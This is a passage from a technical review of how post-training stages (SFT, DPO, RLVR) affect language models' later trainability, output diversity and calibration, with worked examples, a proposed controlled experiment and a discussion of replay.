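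Three of the smaller models also declined without abrupt changes of task, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, although the 27M model fell below its starting point later, at 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. This is another reason to use matched-token controls in a post-training chain.

Larger weights and inactive units accompanied the decline, but neither matched it closely:

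- **Weight size:** The 53M model's weights grew over the first seven cycles, while it was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. The 106M model's weights shrank between cycles 8 and 20, after its decline had begun.
- **Inactive units:** More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53M model became inactive, and nearly 80% in one layer of the 106M model. The 12M model kept getting worse after cycle 5 without any such increase.
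- **Attention heads:** Some heads collapsed, putting nearly all their attention on a few tokens, while others became lazy and spread it almost evenly. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53M model but less common in the 106M model.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe their measurements as correlational and say they found no "smoking gun". None of these measurements is the effective rank of hidden states, so the study can't show whether compression would have matched the decline better.

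### Two opposite results on weight decay

If large weights make a model harder to train, stronger weight decay during pretraining should help. Han, Bordt and colleagues tested this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) by pretraining Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuning them on reasoning, language understanding and safety tasks. They found that decay stronger than the usual 0.1 did help. On the reasoning tasks, 1.0 worked best for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for a model trained on 140.

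At 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 noticeably improved performance after fine-tuning, even though it made the pretraining loss slightly worse, from 2.609 to 2.621. The benefit was therefore not simply due to a better base model.

Kulkarni and colleagues report what looks like the opposite. Their models with low weight decay had the lowest-rank unembedding matrices and often did best even after fine-tuning. But the two studies differ in several ways:

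| | Small OLMo-style models | Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4–75 million | 0.5–4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter in the weight-decay runs | About 110 to 2,000 | 20 or 140 |
| Best weight decay | Often 0.01, out of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.3 or 1.0 on reasoning |
| What "best" refers to | Loss on the Pile after learning code or maths | Performance on the new task |

The last row probably matters most. Low loss on the Pile after fine-tuning means a model has kept its old knowledge, while good performance on the new task means it has learned something. Weak weight decay could help with remembering and strong weight decay with learning, so the results need not conflict. Scale may matter too. Kulkarni and colleagues' smallest models did best with weak decay even before fine-tuning, and Han and colleagues found the best weight decay value fell as tokens per parameter rose.

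Weight decay also shows that the word "rank" can mislead unless the matrix is named. Stronger decay raised the rank of the unembedding matrix in the small models. In OLMo-2 1B, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the combined query-key matrix, which determines where attention goes. Han and colleagues suggest that this lower rank may even help a model adapt by discouraging it from fitting noise.

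They also trained linear classifiers to identify a text's sentiment or topic from its hidden states. Stronger weight decay generally made these classifiers more accurate at every layer, and their accuracy correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning. This suggests that how well the hidden states separate useful categories may matter more than how many directions they use. But weight decay changed the weights, the attention matrices and the amount of overfitting at once, so the experiment can't isolate any one as the cause.

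### Drift from the base model

Drift measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of its base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that it determines how much a model forgets. For each prompt $x$ from the new task, they compute

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the trained one, and then average over the prompts. The value is large when the trained model has become unlikely to give answers that the base model often gave.

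Much of their evidence comes from a small network that labels pictures of digits and is scored only on whether it correctly answers with an odd or even digit. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the base model gives "4" a probability of 50%, "2" a probability of 10% and odd digits the other 40%. RL rewards both even answers, so it can remove the odd ones and scale "4" and "2" up to 83% and 17%. SFT that always labels the picture "2" would also reach perfect accuracy, but it would move probability away from "4", the base model's most likely answer.

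In the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$, the KL divergence from the base model is 0.51 for the RL solution and 2.30 for the SFT solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the perfect solution closest to the base model by this measure. But their main claim uses the direction in their drift formula, which predicts forgetting slightly better, so the proof does not quite cover that claim.

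The digit experiment measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had also learned to classify. Drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 52% to 55% for changes in hidden activations and 34% to 58% for changes in weights. In the most convincing test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated SFT labels that would keep drift as small as possible. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage came from its smaller drift and not from the algorithm itself.

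They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. RL caused less forgetting than SFT at similar scores on the new task, and drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Neither experiment compared drift with the effective rank of hidden states, and the weaker results for activation changes do not test compression.

The experiments are about forgetting, and the claim that drift also reduces plasticity has much less support. Tiwari and colleagues credit smaller drift with part of FST's advantage, but their experiments do not isolate its effect. Drift can also help later learning, as when SFT on worked sequences made later RL possible in Qu's Qwen models. Later learning must therefore depend on what the model learned as it drifted, as well as on how far it drifted.

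*A circuit study with larger drift and less forgetting*

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that an RL model kept more of its earlier skills than an SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence from the base model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions by SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with RL. For each model, they searched for a circuit, a set of attention heads that can by itself reproduce the model's answers to those questions.

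The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. About 68% of these heads were also in the RL model's circuit, compared with 52% in the SFT model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserving circuits may explain the retention of old skills better than staying close to the base model's outputs.

These percentages are less striking when compared with chance. The RL circuit had about 296 heads and the SFT circuit about 265. Random sets of those sizes would include 51% and 46% of the base circuit, so the SFT result is only 6 points above chance. Repeating the search on the base model would show how closely two circuits found in the same model match. If the two searches agreed on only 70% of heads, the RL model would have kept nearly everything the method can detect.

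The result also does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. Rojas Nunez and colleagues define their KL divergence on the benchmarks for old skills, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new task, and a model can drift a lot on one set of prompts and little on the other. Because RL started from the SFT checkpoint, it may also have restored skills that SFT had damaged instead of preserving them. Training both methods directly from the base model and measuring drift on both sets of prompts would resolve both issues.

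### Sensitivity to small changes

A model may also become harder to train because the same change to its weights does more damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found signs of this in OLMo-1B. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of instructions and conversations, and tuned the learning rate for each. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also did worse on general benchmarks, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning.

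In one experiment, researchers pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised the loss more in those models. A lower learning rate could limit the increase, but the model then sometimes learned less of the new task.

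They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let $\sigma_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise in each weight. After the network has learned $n$ features, the expected loss with noise is, in the idealised case,

$$L_n=\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2+2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i+\text{constant}$$

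Learning a feature removes an error of $\sigma_i^2$ but also makes the weights larger, and each layer's weights amplify noise in the other layer. With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a feature of strength 0.8 removes 0.64 from the loss and adds 0.40, so learning it helps. A feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the network would have been more robust without it.

In this network, every new feature also adds a direction to the outputs. Rank and fragility therefore rise together, the opposite of what the compression hypothesis predicts. A high rank might mean that a model has learned many weak features that the next stage of training can easily disrupt.

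Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That fits the power law of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, which predicts that the decline starts at about 9 trillion tokens for a model of that size. For an 8B model, it predicts about 10 trillion, and Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion. If the extrapolation is right, a model like this may have passed that point before post-training begins, so slow learning after post-training would not necessarily be caused by the post-training stages.

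Neither study tested whether SFT, DPO or RLVR makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Anyone with the checkpoints from each stage could test this by adding noise to their weights and comparing how much the loss rises. The test should use both noise of a fixed size and noise proportional to the weights, because fixed-size noise disturbs larger weights less.

### An experiment that could decide

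To find out whether compression causes lost plasticity, one has to change rank without changing the rival explanations. Take one checkpoint and one stage that seems to compress it, such as safety SFT, and train it in four ways:

1. **Ordinary:** the usual training.
2. **Preserved:** the same training with a penalty that keeps the variance of small directions at its starting level.
3. **Narrowed:** the same training with a penalty that shrinks the small directions further.
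4. **Padded:** the same training with extra variance that is irrelevant to any task, enough to match the effective rank of the preserved version.

The narrowed version should shrink small directions and not just inflate large ones, because only shrinking reduces the absolute variance available to a future task. The penalty must also target directions based only on their eigenvalues. Using the future task to select them would remove exactly the information being tested and make the result trivial.

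The padded version can use a fixed module that computes a pseudo-random vector from the preceding tokens and adds it to each hidden state, in directions that hardly affect the model's output. The module stays in place while the model learns the new task. A small amount of added variance can raise effective rank substantially. Suppose 100 directions each have a variance of 1 and 900 others have none. Adding a variance of 0.01 to each of the 900 increases the total variance by 9% but raises effective rank from 100 to about 159.

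All four versions should train on the same texts in the same order for the same number of tokens. Penalties on drift and weight size can keep both equal across versions, with drift measured on the stage's own prompts and on general text. Researchers can then use pilot runs to find settings at which all versions reach the same score on the stage's own task. The final comparison needs new seeds and should include every run, because dropping runs that miss the target score could select models that differ in other ways.

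Each model then goes through the same plasticity test, with at least two new tasks. The explanations predict different results compared with ordinary training:

| What limits later learning | Preserved | Narrowed | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of directions in use | Better | Worse | Better |
| The variance that the new task needs | Better | Worse | No change |
| Drift, weight size or number of tokens | No change | No change | No change |

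The padded version is the most informative because it separates rank from usefulness. For a fair comparison, it should have the same variance after normalisation as the ordinary version along the directions that distinguish the new task's classes.

Eight seeds would take 32 training runs, which is feasible for a 1.5B model with LoRA. If the linear relationship fitted between normalised rank and future-task score in the Qwen chain is causal, a difference of 0.10 in rank should change the score by roughly 6 points. That prediction applies only if the new experiment uses the same rank formula, the same layers and a comparable task.

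The versions could still differ in their number of inactive units and their sensitivity to noise, so both need measuring before the new task begins. If the version with preserved rank learns faster but is also less sensitive to noise, a further run would have to match the versions on sensitivity before the faster learning could be attributed to rank.

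## How to check generalisation and calibration outside the training domain

The compression hypothesis also predicts that a narrowed model will be weaker outside the training domain and less well calibrated, even without further training. Testing this takes questions well beyond the task of the latest stage. After a stage of maths SFT, for example, the tests could be:

| Test | Example | What a poor result suggests |
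|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | School maths problems absent from the training data | The model memorised its training examples |
| Harder versions | Problems with more steps | The skill stops at the difficulty of the training data |
| The same skill in another domain | Physics questions that need the same algebra | The skill depends on the wording or format of the training data |
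| Earlier skills | Translation, general knowledge, code | Forgetting |
| Several samples per question | Share of problems solved at least once in 16 or 256 attempts | Some solutions have become rare |
| Confidence | Probability of the chosen answer, compared with accuracy | Overconfidence or underconfidence |

The checkpoint from before the stage needs the same tests, because a weakness may be older than the stage.

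It can be hard to tell from an average score whether a new skill has failed to generalise or the model has lost an old one. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 physics questions correctly both before and after the maths stage. It may have gained 15 questions through better algebra and lost 15 others because it no longer recalls the formulas. Comparing the answers question by question shows these gains and losses. Sampled answers also vary by chance, so it helps to run the earlier checkpoint twice and count how many answers switch between right and wrong without any training.

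A change in a model's answer format can look like forgetting. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA fell sharply after the maths SFT of Shi and colleagues, which may mean that the model lost knowledge or that it no longer names one of the options. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options, instead of having it write an answer, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

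*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is an influential source for the idea that fine-tuning can damage what pretraining got right. It compares two ways of turning a pretrained network into an image classifier. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new output layer. The classifiers were trained on six datasets and tested on ten others with the same classes but different images. One classifier learned from sketches and was tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Another learned from satellite images of North America and was tested on images of Africa and Europe.

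| Method | Accuracy on familiar kinds of images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better on familiar images and worse on shifted ones. Training the output layer first and then the whole network did best on both.

Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, $f(x)=v^{\top}Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the output layer. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the targets in $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

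$$2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

Each row of this gradient is a combination of training inputs, so training changes the features for the training inputs but not for any input orthogonal to all of them. The output layer adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$ and pretraining has found exactly that feature, with weights $b_1=b_2=1$. The output weight $v$ starts at 0, and $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. Linear probing moves $v$ to 1, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning with very small steps changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, keeping $v^2-b_1^2$ constant, and ends at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. Their product is 1, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the network multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 instead of 1. If linear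 probing comes first, $v$ starts at 1, so there is no error to correct and full fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged.

Stopping early does not help in this example, because $v$ rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and also tested it. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way.

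The result has limits, since full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two test sets that closely copied the training distribution. On a dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones, a difference of about 13%. When the output layer was trained first, both figures were about 0.001. The measurements therefore give stronger support for the claim that training the output layer first reduces feature movement than for the claim that there is a large imbalance between familiar and shifted inputs.

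Distortion also differs from compression. The example has one feature before and after training, so the number of directions in use stays the same, but the network still fails on new inputs.

### What carries over to language models

Pretraining normally fits a language model's output matrix to its hidden states before SFT begins. Most post-training stages therefore don't have the random output layer that causes the damage in the theory. A developer adds one when attaching a new classifier, for instance to sort messages by topic.

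*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses the two-step remedy in language models using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the outputs for others. According to the paper, training the output layer first reduces distortion because predictions are already nearly right when full training begins and the output weights have grown larger. The paper extends this argument to LoRA. The analysis supports the remedy for new classifiers, but it is little evidence about a chain in which every stage inherits the same output matrix.

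Li and colleagues tested robustness after ordinary SFT. They took OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and gave each the same SFT on about 161,000 preferred answers from Anthropic-HH. They then measured loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations and on AlpacaFarm, a different collection of instructions and answers. With longer pretraining, the loss on Anthropic-HH kept falling while the loss on AlpacaFarm rose slightly. They write in the caption to the curves that the AlpacaFarm loss "saturates or gets slightly worse".

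They also trained a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge both copies' answers to AlpacaEval instructions. The Anthropic-HH copy's win rate fell from 14% to 9% with longer pretraining. Effective rank rose with pretraining in this experiment, so higher rank accompanied worse robustness, the opposite of what the compression hypothesis predicts.

Pretraining length is a confound because longer training changes much more than rank. It also changes how easily small weight changes disrupt the model, as Springer and colleagues found in an earlier OLMo model of the same size. The win rate is also hard to interpret because it compares two tuned models. It would fall if the AlpacaFarm copy improved faster, even if the Anthropic-HH copy did not get worse. In another of Li and colleagues' comparisons, Anthropic-HH copies made from late checkpoints won nearly half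 of their contests against the copy made from the final checkpoint. Their quality as chat models was therefore about equal, which supports this explanation.

Effective rank does not always increase with pretraining length, so it may be possible to separate their effects. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.62 between effective rank and accuracy on SciQ's science questions across OLMo-2 1B's pretraining checkpoints. Since effective rank both rises and falls during pretraining, some pairs of checkpoints may have equal rank but very different amounts of training. If the same SFT makes the longer-trained checkpoint less robust, rank can't explain the difference.

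### Better at 16 attempts, worse at 256

A single answer per question can miss a loss of range. The usual remedy is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem $c$ times in $N$ attempts, an unbiased estimate is

$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

averaged over problems. Li and colleagues used 512 attempts per problem on AMC-23, a set of maths competition problems, to follow the RLVR stage of the Tülu model. After 2,400 steps, the model beat its starting point, the DPO checkpoint, at 16 attempts. At 256 attempts, both the starting point and a checkpoint from partway through RLVR did better than the final model. Nguyen and colleagues found the same crossing in their maths runs.

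A simple redistribution of success can produce this crossing. In the table, the model begins with a 2% chance on every problem. RL then raises half of the problems to 50% and eliminates success on the rest:

| | One attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| After RL | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Because effective rank fell during the same stage, Li and colleagues suggest that higher rank helps the model search for solutions. The timing fits, but the table involves no assumption about hidden states, and training could redistribute success this way by changing which answers the model samples.

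A lower score at 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Lucky guesses can inflate the score, especially on problems with short numerical answers, because a model that guesses widely gets many chances to hit the right number. Reading a sample of the rare successes shows whether the reasoning behind them is sound.

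### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of range stage by stage. Their main measure is the average distance between sentence embeddings of 16 answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
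| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The two supervised lines lose diversity at different stages but end at similar levels. Think's SFT answers come from two teacher models, while Instruct's come from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines when and how sharply diversity falls. But the lines also start SFT from different checkpoints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

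Diversity recovers during the Instruct line's SFT, although this is hard to see in the table. The stage starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and ends at 62%. A later stage on broader data can therefore restore much of the diversity that an earlier stage removed. It is unclear whether the later stage revives the old alternatives or teaches new ones.

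Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning format reduces the diversity of answers. They made the Think models skip their reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning block. Diversity hardly changed, while accuracy fell by 18% on the school maths problems of GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, a coding test. They conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the weights.

The weights include the output matrix, however, so the loss may not be in the hidden states. For example, if training doubled every entry of the output matrix, all the token scores would double, but the hidden states on any fixed text would stay the same. Three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would move to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Sampled answers would become more alike even though the effective rank stayed the same.

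Dividing the scores by two would undo that particular change. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Verine and colleagues (2025) in which changing the sampling temperature could not recover diversity lost in training, so real post-training stages probably do more than sharpen all scores equally. They could still move probability from one answer to another without compressing the hidden states. Linking the loss of output diversity to compression would require measuring effective rank on the same Olmo 3 checkpoints and fixed texts.

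The loss of diversity makes majority voting less useful, whatever caused it. Taking the majority answer from 16 samples improved the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right on 93% of single attempts. It is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero maths model and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49%, but voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also twice as diverse as Think's.

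On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting across samples made every model less accurate because the samples agreed on the misconception. Agreement between samples is therefore likely to fail as a measure of confidence on questions like these.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

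$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so ECE is $0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0=0.10$.

ECE depends on how answers are binned. If 80 of the first hundred answers and 70 of the second hundred were right, each group would have a gap of 0.10 between average confidence and accuracy, so ECE would also be 0.10. If all 200 answers were in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and ECE would be zero. Comparisons between checkpoints should use the same bins and report accuracy alongside ECE.

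A model's confidence can be measured from the probability of its answer tokens, a number it writes, or agreement between samples. These measures can differ, particularly after long reasoning. Once a model has written "so the answer is B", the probability of "B" as its final answer is close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Averaging the probability of B over several reasoning samples gives a better estimate of the model's confidence in B.

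### What SFT, DPO and RLVR do to calibration

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) was an early observation that post-training can hurt calibration. Recent studies separate the stages.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared SFT, DPO and RL on Qwen3-4B, using identical data that included classification, general knowledge and school maths. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and RL made calibration worse. However, the DPO pairs were unusual because the rejected answer was an empty string for general-knowledge and maths questions and a random wrong label for classification. Pairs of complete answers might have a different effect.

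*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found the same ordering for SFT and RL. GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did, but it left the model overconfident. SFT gave much better calibration, including on data from outside the training distribution. The researchers also sampled 64 answers per question from the base models and counted how often the final decision had a probability above 99%. They argue that ordinary RLVR can't repair calibration because it can only reinforce answers whose final decision is already close to certain.

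The objectives alone can explain much of this pattern. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a two-option set, and A is the correct answer to 70% of them. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to A.

- **SFT** minimises $-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$. The minimum is at $p=0.7$, which is perfectly calibrated.
- **RLVR** maximises the expected reward, $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$. This keeps growing with $p$, so the best policy answers A every time.
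- **DPO** sees A preferred in 70% of pairs. Its loss is lowest when the log-odds of A have risen by $\ln(0.7/0.3)/\beta$ relative to the reference model. *Know When You're Wrong* used $\beta=0.05$, which makes the rise about 17. If the reference model was at 50%, the odds of A would become about 23 million to one.

Training usually stops long before such extremes, and in RL a penalty limits how far the model drifts from the base model. But in this example the pressure towards overconfidence exists even if the geometry of the hidden states never changes.

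Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary RL hurts calibration, so they changed the reward. Their model also outputs a confidence with its answer, and the reward includes a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when that confidence equals the true chance of being right. Squared error is one such rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the model outputs confidence $q$, the expected error is $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$, which is smallest at $q=0.7$. With this term added, RL improved calibration.

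Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report that RLVR makes models overconfident in wrong answers. They argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, so they train the two separately. On maths and code, their method matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of the methods they compared. Both studies show that RL doesn't have to leave a model badly calibrated. Neither isolates the effect of compression, because a model can learn to report its confidence whether or not its effective rank changes.

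SFT can make calibration worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the Tülu 3 chain and counted the errors that each checkpoint made with high confidence, keeping answers to about three tokens. These errors rose from 63 (0.28%) in the base model to 258 (1.16%) after SFT. Across the Llama and Mistral chains in the study, DPO and RLVR increased them further, by up to 13.7 times. *Know When You're Wrong* may have found a different result for SFT because it trained the model to answer the same kinds of tasks that the tests used, whereas Tülu's SFT covers a broad mixture of instructions.

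The rise in confident errors during Tülu's SFT stage fits poorly with the compression hypothesis, because Li and colleagues found that the 8B model's effective rank also rose during that stage. However, the number of confident errors doesn't measure calibration, since it also depends on how many confident answers the model gives. A model that is right on 99% of its confident answers makes 10 errors in 1,000 such answers and 100 in 10,000, but it is equally well calibrated in both cases.

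### Can similar hidden states cause overconfidence?

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, proposes a more direct link between geometry and confidence. Suppose RL rewards token $y$ in context $i$, where the hidden state is $h_i$ and the next-token probabilities are $p_i$. The resulting update to the output matrix changes the token scores in another context $j$ by

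$$\Delta z_j=\eta\,r\,(h_i\cdot h_j)\,(e_y-p_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $r$ the reward, and $e_y$ a vector with 1 for token $y$ and 0 elsewhere. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are at right angles, the update doesn't affect context $j$. If they point in similar directions and the reward is positive, the score of $y$ rises in context $j$ and every other score falls. Tomihari measured average cosine similarities of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, so a reward in one context should affect scores in many others. Tomihari argues that these updates strengthen existing preferences because the model sampled $y$ from its own distribution.

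The argument is incomplete because token $y$ may be unlikely in context $j$, and raising the probability of an unlikely token makes the distribution flatter. GRPO also gives poor answers negative advantages, which push in the opposite direction. The same training step also changes the hidden states, through a second term that Tomihari treats separately.

The formula uses hidden states without subtracting their mean, so a shared offset is enough to make the inner products positive. This would make anisotropy, but not effective rank, a possible cause of overconfidence.

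Tomihari also tried training the output layer first in RL. This sped up optimisation and made the model more confident, and further analysis suggested that it works differently from Kumar and colleagues' remedy. A developer who uses that remedy in an RL stage should therefore check calibration afterwards.

### Temperature scaling as a test for lost information

Temperature scaling divides every token score by one number, $T$, before the model turns the scores into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. Researchers choose $T$ on held-out questions and then measure ECE on others. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for example, sets aside 1,000 multiple-choice questions for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

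The method is useful here because it changes neither the hidden states nor the ranking of the answers to a question. If adjusting one number repairs calibration, the hidden states and the scores computed from them already contained the information needed for good confidence estimates, and the post-training stage had only put the scores on the wrong scale.

In the ECE example with 200 answers, rescaling confidence with a single temperature removes most of the calibration error, but not all of it. If each question has two options, a temperature of about 2.6 lowers 90% confidence to 70%, which matches the first group's accuracy. It also lowers 60% confidence to 54%, although the second group was right 60% of the time. ECE therefore falls from 0.10 to about 0.03.

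Recalibration can also reduce ECE without helping to identify wrong answers. If a model gave 99% confidence to every answer and was right on 70%, one temperature could bring every confidence down to 70% and ECE to zero, but right and wrong answers would still have the same confidence. A second measure detects this problem by giving the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about which answers are right and 1 if it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. In the example with 200 answers, it is only about 0.55.

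The two measures together, taken before and after a stage, narrow down what happened:

| ECE after fitting $T$ | Separation of right and wrong answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As good as before the stage | The stage changed the scale of the scores |
| Low | Worse than before | Confidence has become less informative, despite the low ECE |
| High | As good as before | Different questions or domains need different corrections |
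| High | Worse than before | The scores have lost information, and the hidden states may have too |

Even the last row does not prove that the hidden states lost information, because the output matrix may no longer use a direction that still exists. One way to check is to train a linear classifier to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is right. If it does as well after the post-training stage as before, the information is still there. Both the temperature and the classifier need testing in domains not used to fit them, since a correction fitted on maths may fail on medical questions.

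No published table for the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain includes the data needed for this test. Liu and colleagues define ECE and plot calibration in a figure, but their tables give only logit entropy. Entropy falls along the chain, which shows that predictions became more confident, but this is a problem only if accuracy did not rise to match. Measuring ECE and separation on those checkpoints, with and without a fitted temperature, would show whether calibration worsened as effective rank fell and whether the refresh stage restored it.

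## How to keep a model trainable through the chain

A short round of general instruction data restored part of the later learning that the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain had lost. Developers can also act earlier by changing a stage's data, limiting how far the stage moves the model, or penalising narrow hidden states and repeated weight changes. An intervention succeeds if it helps the model learn later tasks better; a higher effective rank alone is not enough. The comparison must use the same score on the current stage's task, the same number of tokens and the same adapter capacity.

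An intervention should be compared with ordinary training at the same target score, because training less is the simplest way to protect later learning. Suppose a finished stage scores 70 on its target task and 61 on the future task, while a checkpoint from halfway through scores 68 and 63. A penalty that produces 68 and 62 improves on the finished stage's future-task score, but stopping halfway would have done better with half the compute. Plotting both scores for several checkpoints of the ordinary run gives a curve that the intervention should beat.

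Liu and colleagues use a looser criterion, counting a method as successful if it reduces compression and preserves most of the gain on the target task. But they add that a method which leaves later learning unchanged is "only a geometric intervention". Their tables give numbers only for the refresh stage, and the results for replay and the penalties appear in figures.

### Replay

Replay mixes data from earlier stages, or general text, into the current stage's training data. The loss then includes old examples, so it rises directly if the model gets worse at old tasks. According to the linearised argument of Liu and colleagues, the old examples also spread the gradients over more directions, so the stage stretches the hidden states less along any one of them.

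Liu and colleagues test replay at 5%, 10% and 20% of a fixed token total. For a stage of 100 million tokens, the budget is:

| Replay share | Target tokens at a fixed total | Replay tokens | Total needed to keep 100 million target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 million | 5 million | 105 million |
| 10% | 90 million | 10 million | 111 million |
| 20% | 80 million | 20 million | 125 million |

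If the total number of training steps is fixed, adding replay may lower the target score simply because the model sees less target data. Keeping all the target data avoids this but multiplies the number of steps by $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the replay share.

Replay can even improve performance on the target task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, maths or code. They added web text to the fine-tuning and shortened pretraining by the same number of steps, so the total stayed constant and the model still saw all the target data. To match the loss reached with the best replay share for each domain, standard fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times for maths and 1.09 times for code.

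Replaying web text still helped in a second setup with one continuous learning-rate schedule and no optimiser reset. There, replay was worth 2.06 times as much data for instructions, 1.85 for maths and 1.53 for code. Replay may repair damage that a fresh optimiser and a new schedule cause at the start of fine-tuning, but that can't be the only reason it helps. The benefit disappeared for code when Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the target data into pretraining, so replay should help most in a stage whose data is new to the model.

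In their closest experiment to a real chain, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on human demonstrations of web navigation. Meta has not released the data from the previous stage, so they replayed public instruction data instead, and accuracy rose by up to 4.5%.

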